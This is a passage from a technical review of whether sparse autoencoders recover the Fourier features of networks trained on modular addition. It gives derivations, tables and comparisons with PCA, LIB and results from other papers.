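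The directions that stayed mixed are not all failures. Bushnaq and colleagues expected nearly pure frequencies before attention, because multiplying two different frequencies there would produce terms that don't help with addition, but they saw less reason to expect purity just before the output weights. In four further training runs, Nanda and colleagues found only three or four key frequencies per network, which need six or eight directions at the output. If Bushnaq's networks were similar, the fixed list of ten would have to include at least two directions from outside the key planes.

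PCA performs well because, over all values of a, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, and the sine and cosine of one frequency have the same variance. If the frequency planes are at right angles and each frequency has a different amplitude, every principal component must lie in the plane of a single frequency. When two frequencies have the same amplitude, PCA can return any mixture of them. A near-tie in amplitude could explain the poor result with seed 4, although the experiment did not test for one.

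LIB included fewer directions that seemed to have no effect on later layers. Among the first 25 directions after attention, Bushnaq and colleagues counted 14 such directions under PCA and three under LIB, summed over the five networks. They also removed connections between directions in neighbouring layers until accuracy fell below 99.9%. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two.

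In one network, an algorithm that groups strongly connected directions mostly separated the frequencies. The most important frequencies were 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this network because it was their simplest, and that they tuned the grouping for it. They also say the groups were less clear in the other networks.

So a researcher can find many of the frequency planes without labels or sparsity. Modular addition suits such methods because it needs few directions. In recurrent networks, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* found six to eight significant frequencies per training run, and the rank of the main weight matrices was always exactly twice that number. Such a network has far more dimensions than Fourier features, whereas sparse autoencoders are designed for networks with more features than dimensions. On two small language models,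 LIB directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this is because language models store more features than they have dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders on networks built from sine waves

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to coordinate networks, which take a pixel's position and output its colour. Each network has five hidden layers of 256 neurons. In one design, SIREN, every neuron applies a sine function. The other, FFMLP, first converts the position into a fixed set of random waves and then uses ordinary ReLU layers. Some networks learned a single image, while others learned ten images of one type, such as faces or brain scans, with shared hidden layers and separate output weights for each image.

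The study trains a separate TopK autoencoder on every hidden layer, with 4,096 atoms and k = 32. It then maps the pixels on which each latent is active:

- In the SIREN trained on ten images, the strongest latents are active in compact patches at every depth. Together the patches tile the image, and their positions don't depend on what the images show.
- In a SIREN trained on one image, the early layers also have patches, but latents take on the shape of the image in the last layer for faces and in the last two for brain scans.
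- In FFMLP, the first hidden layer has diagonal speckle that reflects its wave inputs. From the third layer onwards, the latents trace the outlines of faces or brains.

Fourier patterns therefore appear only in the first layer of FFMLP, where the designers supplied the waves. The SIREN result is more relevant to modular addition. Each neuron in SIREN's first hidden layer computes the sine of a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so its activations are waves by construction, but the autoencoder still represented them with patches.

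Removing an atom changes the picture where its latent is active, so the patches are not just an artifact of the visualization. In the SIREN trained on ten images, removing one of the strongest third-layer atoms damaged only the patch it covered, while removing one from the same layer of FFMLP damaged the whole image.

However, the autoencoder's settings explain part of the result. With 32 active latents per pixel (k = 32) and 4,096 in total, the average latent can be active on at most 32/4,096 of the pixels, or 0.8%, if none is dead (never active). The study reports about 1% for the SIREN trained on ten images. It also varied the dictionary size from 1,024 to 8,192 latents and k from 4 to 128, and found that latents were active on a smaller fraction of pixels whenever the dictionary grew. This is almost guaranteed, because at k = 32 dividing by the larger number of latents lowers the average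 from 3.1% to 0.4%. The study also used this fraction as the deciding criterion for choosing 4,096 latents, with smaller values preferred.

Limiting each pixel to k = 32 active latents doesn't force a latent's active pixels to be adjacent. At the same settings, latents from the first layer of FFMLP were active on scattered pixels, so the compact patches reflect something about SIREN's activations. But a latent that follows half a wave is active on about half the pixels, and with k = 32 at most 64 latents can be active that often. The dictionary could therefore consist of half-waves only if nearly all its latents were dead. The study also did not score latents against waves. It based its description of their shapes on maps of the five to eight strongest latents in each layer.

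### How far the results carry over to group arithmetic

None of the four experiments combines a network that has learned a group operation, a sparse dictionary, and a score against the waves.

| Experiment | Network's task | Dictionary | Comparison with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Modular addition | Sparse crosscoder | None |
| Xu | Four operations modulo 97 | TopK, 512 latents, k = 32 | None for the latents |
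| Bushnaq and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | Not sparse | Share of variance in one Fourier term |
| *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* | Reproducing images | TopK, 4,096 latents, k = 32 | By eye |

Filling this gap would take little effort, since the networks are small and their designs are public, but the score has to be chosen carefully. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* measures the share of variance in hidden layers that depends on a + b alone. That score would not show whether a dictionary has recovered the Fourier features, because a latent that fires for a single value of a + b and a latent that is a pure wave in a + b both score 1.

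Bushnaq and colleagues' single-term score separates them, but even a perfect half-wave would fail its 90% cut-off. To compare an autoencoder fairly with LIB or PCA, a researcher could pair latents whose atoms point in opposite directions and subtract one from the other, which restores the full wave.

The choice of layer could also determine whether an autoencoder recovers the Fourier features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that has learned modular addition. Four frequencies account for much of the variance in its self-attention blocks, but its early embedding layer is not yet concentrated on the frequencies that the network uses to add. An autoencoder trained on that embedding could miss those frequencies because of the layer, not because of a flaw in the autoencoder.

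Whether the tiling in SIREN predicts tiling in modular addition depends mostly on the settings. SIREN's first layer has up to 256 different waves, nearly all of them non-zero at any given pixel, but the autoencoder could use only 32 latents at a time, too few to give each wave its own latent. An addition network with five key frequencies needs fewer active latents. At its output, 20 latents can reproduce all five circles, with four per plane pointing along the positive and negative cosine and sine directions, and at most ten are active at once. Xu's autoencoder, with k = 32, could represent this code, although most of its 512 latents would then be dead or redundant. It could also represent element latents, since only one would be active for each sum. The limit on active latents therefore allows either code in modular addition, and the outcome depends on which one scores better on the training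 objective.

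## Why the sparsity objective favours one latent per group element

For the L1 penalty, we can calculate which code scores better if we idealise the activations slightly. Suppose that the activation depends only on the sum, c = a + b, and consists of perfect circles:

x(c) = Σ_k a_k (cos(2πkc/p) u_k + sin(2πkc/p) v_k).

Here k runs over the key frequencies, and a_k is the radius of the circle for frequency k. The directions u_k and v_k all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

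These waves are a poor fit for sparse coding, which assumes that each feature is zero on most inputs. When p is an odd prime, cos(2πkc/p) is never zero, and sin(2πkc/p) is zero only at c = 0. With p = 113 and five key frequencies, all ten waves are nonzero on 112 of the 113 sums. The network also has 512 neurons, so it can represent ten directions without superposition.

### A lower bound on L1

Let z be the autoencoder's code, since c now stands for the sum. If unit-length atoms d_j reconstruct x exactly, then x = Σ_j z_j d_j with no negative z_j, and the triangle inequality gives

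‖x‖ ≤ Σ_j z_j‖d_j‖ = Σ_j z_j = ‖z‖₁.

The L1 norm is the length of a path from the origin to x made of steps along the atoms, so it is at least the straight-line distance from the origin to x. It equals that distance only if every active atom points in the same direction as x.

Because cos² + sin² = 1, every x(c) has the same length, √(Σa_k²), and no two of them point in the same direction. A dictionary can therefore reach the minimum on every sum only if it has a separate atom along each x(c), active for that sum alone. These are element latents, and any dictionary with M ≥ p has room for them. (In a smaller dictionary some sums must share atoms, and the best code depends on M.)

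Allowing some reconstruction error leads to the same answer. If the reconstruction x̂ has length r, then L1 is at least r, and x̂ is at least |‖x‖ − r| away from x. Hence

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ≥ ½(‖x‖ − r)² + λr.

For λ below ‖x‖, the right-hand side is smallest at r = ‖x‖ − λ, where it equals λ‖x‖ − λ²/2. Element latents reach this minimum if each takes the value ‖x‖ − λ on its own sum.

### The cost of keeping frequencies apart

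A frequency-pure dictionary must reconstruct each circle separately. The part of x(c) in plane k has length a_k, and only atoms in that plane contribute to it, so their activations must sum to at least a_k. The total L1 is therefore at least Σa_k, which is larger than √(Σa_k²) whenever there is more than one key frequency. The table gives the calculated sparsity penalties for exact reconstruction with p = 113 and five circles of radius 1.

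| Dictionary | Atoms | Active latents per sum | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element latents | 113 | 1 | √5, or 2.24 |
| Pure, with one atom per sum in every plane | 565 | 5 | 5 |
| Pure, with positive and negative cosine and sine axes | 20 | 10 (5 at c = 0) | about 6.37 on average |

The signed axes have a total sparsity penalty above 5 because most points on a circle lie between two axes. In each plane, a point halfway between two axes has a penalty of √2 instead of 1, and the average over the circle is 4/π, or about 1.27. Splitting each plane into more atoms removes this excess. Merging all five planes into one atom per sum reduces the penalty much further, from 5 to 2.24.

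Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that splitting lowers the loss for any feature that fills a sphere in two or more dimensions. In a plane, their argument starts from a dictionary with just two axes, whose latents may be negative:

1. The L1 penalty shrinks each coordinate by λ, so the reconstruction misses x by λ along both axes.
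2. For points between the two positive axes, this residual lies along the diagonal and has length √2·λ.
3. As the value of a new latent along the diagonal rises from zero, the squared-error term falls at a rate of √2·λ while the penalty grows at a rate of only λ.

The new latent therefore lowers the loss, even though the two axes could already reconstruct every point. The proof works for any new direction in the plane other than the axes and their negatives, as long as λ is below a_k/√2.

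*C²R* (2026) proves the two-feature case of merging planes, in which one latent with value √(z₁² + z₂²) replaces two latents with values z₁ and z₂. Merging lowers the L1 penalty, and the same reduction leads to absorption. *C²R* extends the claim to TopK on the grounds that the merged latent leaves room to reconstruct other features. The idealised activations contain no other features, so a TopK limit with room for the signed axes, such as Xu's, favours neither the signed axes nor element latents, whereas the L1 penalty favours element latents.

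The circles in a trained network differ in size, but this barely changes the ratio of sparsity penalties. When Nanda and colleagues projected the MLP activations onto their ten directions, the waves had amplitudes of roughly 44, 42, 45, 67 and 64 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the radii are in those proportions, the sparsity penalty for a pure dictionary is at least 2.19 times that for element latents, compared with 2.24 times for equal circles.

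### Whether the encoder can do it

The lower bound assumes that we can choose the best code for each activation. A real autoencoder must compute the code with its encoder, and each ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) reports that ReLU autoencoders therefore fail on concepts that such a boundary can't separate from the rest of the data.

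Element latents pass this test because every x(c) has the same length. The inner product of two activations is

x(c) · x(c′) = Σ_k a_k² cos(2πk(c − c′)/p),

which equals ‖x‖² when c′ = c and is smaller for every other sum. Let m be its largest value over the other sums. It depends only on the difference c − c′, so all the latents can use the same threshold:

z_c = g · ReLU(x(c) · x − m), with g = (‖x‖ − λ)/(‖x‖² − m).

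This latent takes the optimal value, ‖x‖ − λ, on its own sum and is zero on all others. For the five frequencies in the 2023 transformer, with all radii set to 1, the inner product is 5 for the right sum. The next highest value is 2.59, for sums that differ from the right one by 16, which leaves a comfortable margin for noise.

Equal length also matters in training. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on synthetic points from a single circle. The autoencoders tiled the circle with latents that each covered a short arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not tile, and adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss.

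The encoder may explain the difference. A latent for one narrow direction must not activate on points at distance 2 in neighbouring directions, so it needs a threshold close to 2. With that threshold, it would also fail to activate on points at distance 0.5 in its own direction.

### A case small enough to check by hand

When p = 7 and the key frequencies are 1 and 2, both with radius 1, every x(c) has squared length 2. For example, x(3) has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) in the first plane and (0.62, −0.78) in the second. For this case, the table shows the element latent for sum 0 and compares the total L1 of seven element latents with that of eight signed Fourier atoms.

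| Sum | Inner product with x(0) | Latent for sum 0 | L1, element latents | L1, signed Fourier atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.60 |
| 2 or 5 | −1.12 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.53 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.28 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.74 |

The encoder subtracts a threshold of 0.40 from the inner product, which leaves 1.60 for sum 0 and nothing positive for any other sum. Multiplying by 0.88 gives 1.41, the value needed for exact reconstruction. The other six latents work the same way.

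The signed Fourier atoms have an average L1 of 2.54 over the seven sums, and they need four active latents on every sum except 0, where they need two. The element dictionary has a lower L1, fewer active latents and one fewer atom in total. But each of its atoms lies half in one frequency plane and half in the other, so none comes close to a purity of 0.9.

### One latent per datapoint

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that one atom per datapoint is an optimal solution for any data, including modular addition, if the dictionary is large enough. This result goes back to 2008 work by Francis Bach and colleagues. If a datapoint activates two different atoms, a third atom pointing in the datapoint's direction can give the same reconstruction with less total activity.

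Sometimes fewer atoms are enough. Dorrell's autoencoder has a learned bias, so the atoms only have to describe where each datapoint lies relative to that bias. Datapoints on the same ray from the bias can share an atom, and those within a distance λ of the bias don't need one. For small λ, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. By symmetry, the geometric median of the activations x(c) is the origin. The activations for the p sums lie on p different rays from the origin, so the smallest optimal dictionary has p atoms.

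Without its sine, a cosine's values all lie on one line, which gives two rays from the bias. Two latents pointing in opposite directions are then optimal however large the dictionary is, one for the positive half of the wave and one for the negative half. Dorrell uses this to explain the pairs of opposite latents that other researchers found in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, a language model. The objective splits a frequency plane because the cosine and sine together form a circle instead of a line.

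Dorrell also gives a test for whether another latent could lower the loss. It could if the reconstruction error on any datapoint exceeds λ. With element latents, the error on each x(c) is exactly λ, so another latent would not lower the loss. A pure dictionary with one atom per sum in every plane has an error of λ in each of the five planes, which combine to √5λ, or about 2.24λ. Spare latents would therefore lower its loss by mixing frequencies.

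The ReLU construction above shows that a real autoencoder can reach the optimum for the activations x(c). Dorrell's theory does not guarantee this in general, because it optimises the code directly, without an encoder, and a real encoder might be unable to produce the optimal code.

### Is it a fair test?

An autoencoder with element latents can be read as having missed the algorithm, because the network computes with ten directions but no latent corresponds to a frequency. Two networks with completely different key frequencies would give latents with the same pattern of activity, each active for one sum. So would a network that gave every sum its own unrelated direction, as a lookup table might.

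The atoms still contain the frequencies, and a Fourier transform over the sums recovers each plane from them. But the same transform works on the original activations, so the autoencoder has not helped to find the waves.

On the other reading, the autoencoder has correctly identified the sum. Each value of the sum occurs on one input in 113, so it is the kind of rare feature that sparse coding is meant to find, and computing the sum is the network's whole task. Bhalla and colleagues make a similar, more general defence of sparse autoencoders. They argue that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, and that many negative findings come from interpreting one direction at a time.

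Naming a sum in modular addition takes fewer bits than giving its wave coordinates. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) argues that a code can be too sparse, and estimates that for GPT-2 an autoencoder's code takes 1,405 bits per token, while a code with a separate atom for every possible activation takes 13,993. Modular addition has only 113 sums, however, so naming one takes 6.8 bits, while ten wave coordinates take 70 at 7 bits each, the precision used in the GPT-2 estimate. The waves take fewer bits only if we also count the bits needed to store the dictionary, because they need ten directions instead of 113.

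The balance can differ in other networks. For visual concepts, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that descriptions are shortest when atoms are grouped in blocks of two to four dimensions, similar in size to a two-dimensional frequency plane.

Modular addition is a fair test of whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a network computes with, and learning element latents instead is a failure, though a predictable one. As a guide to language models, however, the test is unusually harsh, because the same variable determines the position on all five circles for every input, so merging them greatly reduces the sparsity penalty.

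Dalili and Mahdavi found rings for the days of the week and for the months in Mistral-7B, another language model. Most text doesn't mention a day and a month together, so merging those rings would do little to increase sparsity. Splitting each ring into separate latents would still increase it. In the autoencoder they examined, 12 latents contributed most to the representation of months.

### Real activations and trained autoencoders

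The calculation assumes that activations vary only with the sum, but real activations also vary with other things. Bushnaq and colleagues needed waves in both a + b and a − b to label the activations of their transformers. Even along the ten directions of the 2023 transformer, pure waves in a + b leave a little of the variance unexplained.

If pairs with the same sum have slightly different activations, they lie on different rays. The best unlimited dictionary then has one latent per pair, up to 12,769 in total, instead of one per sum. If a pair's activation deviates from x(c) by a distance ε at right angles to it, giving the pair its own atom lowers the loss by less than ε²/2, which is small when the variation is small. In a pizza network, where the circles shrink as a and b move apart, the activations also differ in length, and the results of Michaud and colleagues suggest that training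 might then produce less tiling.

Training may also fail to find the optimum. Dalili and Mahdavi show that a dictionary made of the axes of one plane, with the remaining latents duplicating those axes, is not a local minimum of the L1 loss, because rotating a duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. They don't show where training ends up, and they exclude TopK from the result. Dorrell shows that poor local optima disappear once a dictionary is wide enough, but for 113 different activations the proof requires 6,441 latents.

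Evidence from trained autoencoders is mixed, and all of it comes from language models. Dorrell tested a condition that every pair of latents must meet at an optimum and found no violations among 14 million pairs in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, though meeting the condition doesn't prove that the autoencoder is optimal. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1-8B and found that they typically spread a curved feature over many overlapping latents, more than its dimension requires, without dividing it into separate pieces. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit, rather than one latent per year. The last-digit latents were periodic, active every ten years.

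## How dictionary size and the sparsity setting change the result

A dictionary needs at least 113 latents to have one element latent for each sum, so a smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations in some other way. The result then depends on the dictionary size M and on how tightly training limits latent activity. Unless attributed to a named experiment, the numbers below are calculated for the same idealised activations as before, with p = 113 and five perpendicular circles of radius 1, assuming exact reconstruction.

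### The smallest dictionaries

The five circles, one for each key frequency, span ten dimensions. Latents can't be negative, so combinations of ten atoms cover only a cone, while the activations point in all directions. Reconstructing the activations therefore takes at least eleven atoms, which can be placed at the corners of the ten-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, centred on the origin. Ten of the eleven latents are then active on a typical sum, and their L1 norm averages about 12 if this shape has a random orientation. With K key frequencies the minimum is 2K + 1 atoms, so a dictionary for the recurrent networks in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, which have six to eight frequencies, would need 13 to 17.

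A learned bias lowers the minimum average L1 to 10. An autoencoder reaches this minimum with one atom along each of the ten waves and a bias of −1 along each. Each latent then equals its wave plus 1, which is never negative and averages 1, so the ten latents sum to 10 on average.

With a small dictionary and a bias, the L1 penalty favours pure frequencies. An equal mix of two frequencies dips to about −1.4, so the bias would have to add 1.4 to keep the latent from going negative. The latent's average value would then be 1.4, compared with 1 for a pure frequency. This setting may therefore be the best place to look for Fourier features with an L1 penalty. The prediction is easy to test, but it covers only the plane for each frequency, and cosine and sine could still appear at any rotation within that plane.

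Each atom beyond the tenth lets one more wave have separate latents for its positive and negative halves, which lowers that wave's average L1 contribution from 1 to 2/π, or 0.64. At M = 20 every wave has two latents, so the dictionary consists of the signed Fourier axes and the average L1 is 6.37.

### Why mixed axes cost less than pure ones

With 20 atoms, we could also choose ten other perpendicular directions in the same space and give each a positive and a negative latent. Any such set reconstructs the activations exactly. These sets can differ in their L1 penalty, which depends on the activations' average absolute value along each direction.

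A cosine's values are often near its extremes. Its average absolute value is 0.64 and its standard deviation is 0.71, a ratio of 0.90. A sum of several waves with different frequencies has more values near zero and is closer to a Gaussian, for which the ratio is 0.80. Rotating the axes doesn't change the total variance, so if every axis mixed enough frequencies to look Gaussian, L1 would fall from 6.37 to about 5.64.

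This approximation treats the five phases as independent, although a single sum determines them all. It also treats a mix of five waves as Gaussian, which is only roughly true. With equal shares of all five waves on every axis, the ratio is 0.81, which gives an L1 of about 5.72. Mixing frequencies in pairs already brings the ratio to 8/π², also about 0.81, so most of the saving comes from that first step.

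Turning an axis by a small angle ε (in radians) towards another frequency lowers its average absolute value by about 0.16ε². The Fourier axes are therefore at a local maximum of L1 among signed axes, so gradient descent would move away from them.

Mixing lowers L1 less when the circles have different radii, because combining a large wave with a small one evens out their variances, which raises L1 for a given total variance. With the amplitudes that Nanda and colleagues measured in the 2023 transformer, full mixing lowers L1 by about 8% instead of 10%. If the radii varied by about half their mean, full mixing would not lower L1 at all, but mixing circles of similar size still would.

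Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, explains why the penalty pushes the wrong way. A mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the method looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why some criterion of this kind is necessary. If activations equal Az, they also equal (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M, so the data alone can't identify A.

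Minimising L1 can separate features that are usually zero. A sparse signal has a smaller average absolute value than a Gaussian of the same variance, and mixing it with other signals at fixed variance raises that value. A wave's average absolute value is larger than the Gaussian's, so mixing waves lowers it, and minimising L1 favours the mixtures. Maximising the average absolute value would separate the frequencies, but no sparse autoencoder is trained to do that.

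### Between 20 and 113 atoms

Suppose a frequency-pure dictionary has more than 20 atoms, with m of them evenly spaced around each circle. Neighbouring atoms are then 2π/m apart. A point on the circle lies between two atoms, and if φ is its angle from the midpoint between them, the two latents that reconstruct it add up to

cos φ / cos(π/m).

Averaging over φ from −π/m to π/m gives the cost of one circle of radius 1:

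tan(π/m) / (π/m).

This is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.10 for six, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. The excess over 1 shrinks roughly as 1/m² for m atoms, so the first few extra atoms bring nearly all the benefit. Six atoms per plane meet the earlier cut-off for splitting, and a pure dictionary has that many at M = 30.

Larger circles get slightly more atoms than smaller ones. If one more atom would bring the same gain on every circle, the number of atoms on a circle, m, is proportional to the cube root of its radius. In the 2023 transformer, the strongest frequency has 1.6 times the amplitude of the weakest, so it would get about 17% more atoms.

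A pure dictionary can't get below an L1 of 5 however finely it splits the circles, but a mixed dictionary can do so well before M reaches 113. For example, a dictionary can combine 20 mixed signed axes with element latents for some of the sums. On each of those sums, one latent with value 2.24 replaces ten latents that total about 5.72, so each added latent lowers the average L1 by about 0.03.

| M | Dictionary | Active latents | Average L1 |
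|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pure, one atom per wave, with a bias | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | Evenly spread, random orientation | 10 | about 12 |
| 15 | Pure, three atoms per plane | 10 | 8.27 |
| 20 | Pure, four atoms per plane | 10 | 6.37 |
| 20 | Mixed signed axes | 10 | about 5.7 |
| 40 | Pure, eight atoms per plane | 10 | 5.27 |
| 40 | Mixed signed axes and 20 element latents | 1 or 10 | about 5.1 |
| 80 | Pure, sixteen atoms per plane | 10 | 5.07 |
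| 80 | Mixed signed axes and 60 element latents | 1 or 10 | about 3.9 |
| 113 | Element latents | 1 | 2.24 |

The combined dictionaries probably aren't the best possible, but they still beat the pure ones. A ReLU encoder could not compute their codes exactly, because the axis latents would have to drop to zero at isolated sums and stay linear everywhere else. So the comparison shows what the objective rewards, but a trained autoencoder may learn a compromise.

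### Tiling in trained autoencoders

Michaud and colleagues model splitting as the allocation of a limited number of latents among features. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that a feature's loss falls as n^−β when it is given n latents. In an optimal autoencoder, each additional latent goes where it reduces the expected loss most, either to a common curved feature that already has latents or to a rare feature that has none. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size M. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), because the common curved features take most of the latents. In one simulation, a single curved feature took so many latents that only 3 million features were found with a dictionary of 100 million.

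Experiments by Michaud and colleagues on synthetic shapes suggest that either case is possible. When autoencoders were trained on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, their loss fell very slowly as they grew, with β around 0.05. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the distance from the origin also varied, the loss levelled off early, at about two latents per dimension, for both ReLU autoencoders and JumpReLU autoencoders, which add a learned threshold to each latent. Michaud and colleagues think these smaller dictionaries consist of a positive and a negative latent for each axis. For a circle that means four latents, as in the signed Fourier axes.

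Two assumptions of the allocation model fail in modular addition. All five circles are present on every input, whereas the model is built for rare features, and there are no rarer features to take up spare latents. The model also assigns each latent to one feature, which excludes mixed axes and element latents by assumption. Michaud and colleagues make this second assumption for convenience and acknowledge that absorption violates it.

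Autoencoders do tile some curves in language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten latents covered this curve. For example, one was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

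Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and the ten latents together reconstruct the 150 averages closely, with small kinks near each atom. This is the code behind the tangent formula, on a curve instead of a circle. Noise is a likely reason the crosscoder didn't learn one latent per count. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters, so the model doesn't represent the count exactly. A network that adds modulo 113 has to distinguish every sum from its neighbours, which makes element latents far more feasible.

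Dictionaries of three different sizes tiled the character count in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence against the concern that larger dictionaries keep dividing a curve more finely. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling, since no count is below zero. If so, we shouldn't expect the same stability in modular addition, where the circles have no starting point and a tiling shifted by any amount works equally well. Gurnee and colleagues also found some splitting by line width, with three latents that covered about the same range of counts but responded differently depending on the width.

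Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active, which lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours this solution once the dictionary is large enough. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger autoencoders carried new information, some were finer versions of a latent in a smaller one, and some resembled several latents from a smaller one at once.

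Element latents combine positions on five circles in the same way. If the five positions were independent, covering every combination would take 113⁵ latents, or about 18 billion. But the sum determines all five positions, so 113 latents are enough, one for each possible sum.

Leask and colleagues break combined latents down by training a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. In their best-known example, a latent for Einstein decomposes into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". This would not help with an element dictionary, because its atoms are the activations x(c) divided by their common length. The second autoencoder would be trained on the same data as the first, only rescaled, so the same problem would remain.

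### The strength of the L1 penalty

Raising the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every latent, and in a pure dictionary the weakest frequencies disappear first. With signed axes, the penalty reduces the magnitude of each wave's value by λ, so a circle of radius a disappears completely at λ = a. If the radii equal the amplitudes measured in the 2023 transformer, frequency 35 disappears at a λ of about 42, followed by 14 at about 44, 41 at about 45, 52 at about 64 and 42 at about 67. Element latents disappear only when λ reaches the length of the whole activation, about 120.

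The recovery test fails at a much lower λ. With signed axes, shrinkage alone exceeds the 10% error the test allows in a plane once λ is above about 0.24a. In the same transformer, that threshold is about 10 for the weakest frequency and 16 for the strongest. At a λ of 13, only the two strongest frequencies would pass, even if every atom pointed in exactly the right direction. Refitting the sizes of the latents before scoring would remove much of this error.

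Refitting wouldn't correct which sums a latent is active on. A signed latent is active on half the sums when the penalty λ is tiny, but on only a third when λ is half the radius, and a third is the cut-off for splitting. A strong penalty could therefore make four atoms per plane count as split. Reporting the number of atoms in each plane alongside the test would reveal this mistake.

A weak penalty has a different drawback, because it hardly distinguishes between dictionaries. With five circles of radius 1, the best loss for element latents is lower than the best loss for a pure dictionary by

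2.76λ − 2λ²,

for λ up to 1. At λ = 0.01 the difference is 0.027, compared with a loss of 2.5 for reconstructing nothing. Training would remove the large reconstruction error first and have only a slight slope to follow afterwards. So an autoencoder trained with a very small λ could stop far from element latents simply because the remaining gain is small, and its atoms would then depend largely on where they started.

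### A fixed number of active latents

With 20 atoms and k of at least 10, a TopK autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error using any signed basis of the ten dimensions (each basis vector and its negative). TopK minimises only reconstruction error, so its objective does not favour the Fourier axes over any other such basis.

Pure dictionaries are also a tiny minority of the possible bases. A rotation in ten dimensions has 45 independent angles, and only five of them, one within each frequency plane, keep a pure dictionary pure. If training picked a basis at random, its atoms would have an average purity of 0.46, no better than the random control described earlier. A low purity score at k = 32, the value in Xu's experiment, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the network uses waves.

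In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) look for conditions under which two training runs must learn nearly the same atoms and codes. One condition is that no two atoms always occur together. Their modified TopK allows negative values, so one atom can represent both halves of a wave, which would otherwise take two opposed atoms. Ten atoms would then be enough for modular addition, but with k = 10 all ten would be active on nearly every sum, which breaks the condition. Nelson and colleagues point out that atoms that vary from run to run can't be reliable estimates of any true features. A first experiment that takes little compute would be to train the same autoencoder twice and compare the atoms.

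Below k = 10, TopK again favors mixed axes. For example, with M = 20 and k = 5, exactly one of the cosine and the sine in each Fourier plane has a square above one half (apart from ties), so the five largest values on the Fourier axes are the larger of the two from each plane. They retain 1/2 + 1/π of the variance, or 82%. On mixed axes the values are closer to Gaussian, so a few large ones carry more of the total, and the top five retain roughly 90%. A pure dictionary needs all 565 atoms to reconstruct everything with five active latents.

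At k = 1 and M of at least 113, exact reconstruction requires a separate element latent for each sum, because no two activations point in the same direction. With fewer atoms, some sums have to share an atom. For the frequencies of the 2023 transformer, the best partner for a sum is the one 16 away, and a dictionary of 57 atoms that pairs sums this way can still retain about 76% of the variance. The shared atoms are only slightly purer than element latents, with 26% of their squared length in their largest plane compared with 20%.

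Bhalla and colleagues varied k in TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, trained on synthetic data. To make the data, they placed 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions (six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres and spirals) and added up a few shapes at a time. They then measured how well a small group of atoms could reconstruct each shape. The score peaked near k = 4. With lower k the autoencoders broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and with higher k many redundant latents were active at each point.

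The results at the smallest and largest k match the calculations for modular addition, where k = 1 gives element latents and a large k allows almost anything. But the calculations give no reason to expect an intermediate k to work better. In Bhalla's data, a circle appears with different other shapes on different inputs, so an atom that mixed two shapes would often misrepresent one of them. In modular addition, however, the five circles always appear together.

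### Tests on synthetic dictionaries

These calculations all compare the best codes that a dictionary allows, but a real autoencoder must learn its dictionary by gradient descent. The clearest evidence of how well it does this comes from synthetic data in which researchers choose the true directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each input was a sum of about 20 of these directions with positive coefficients. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, so both settings matched the data. A direction counted as found if at least one of the autoencoder's learned directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

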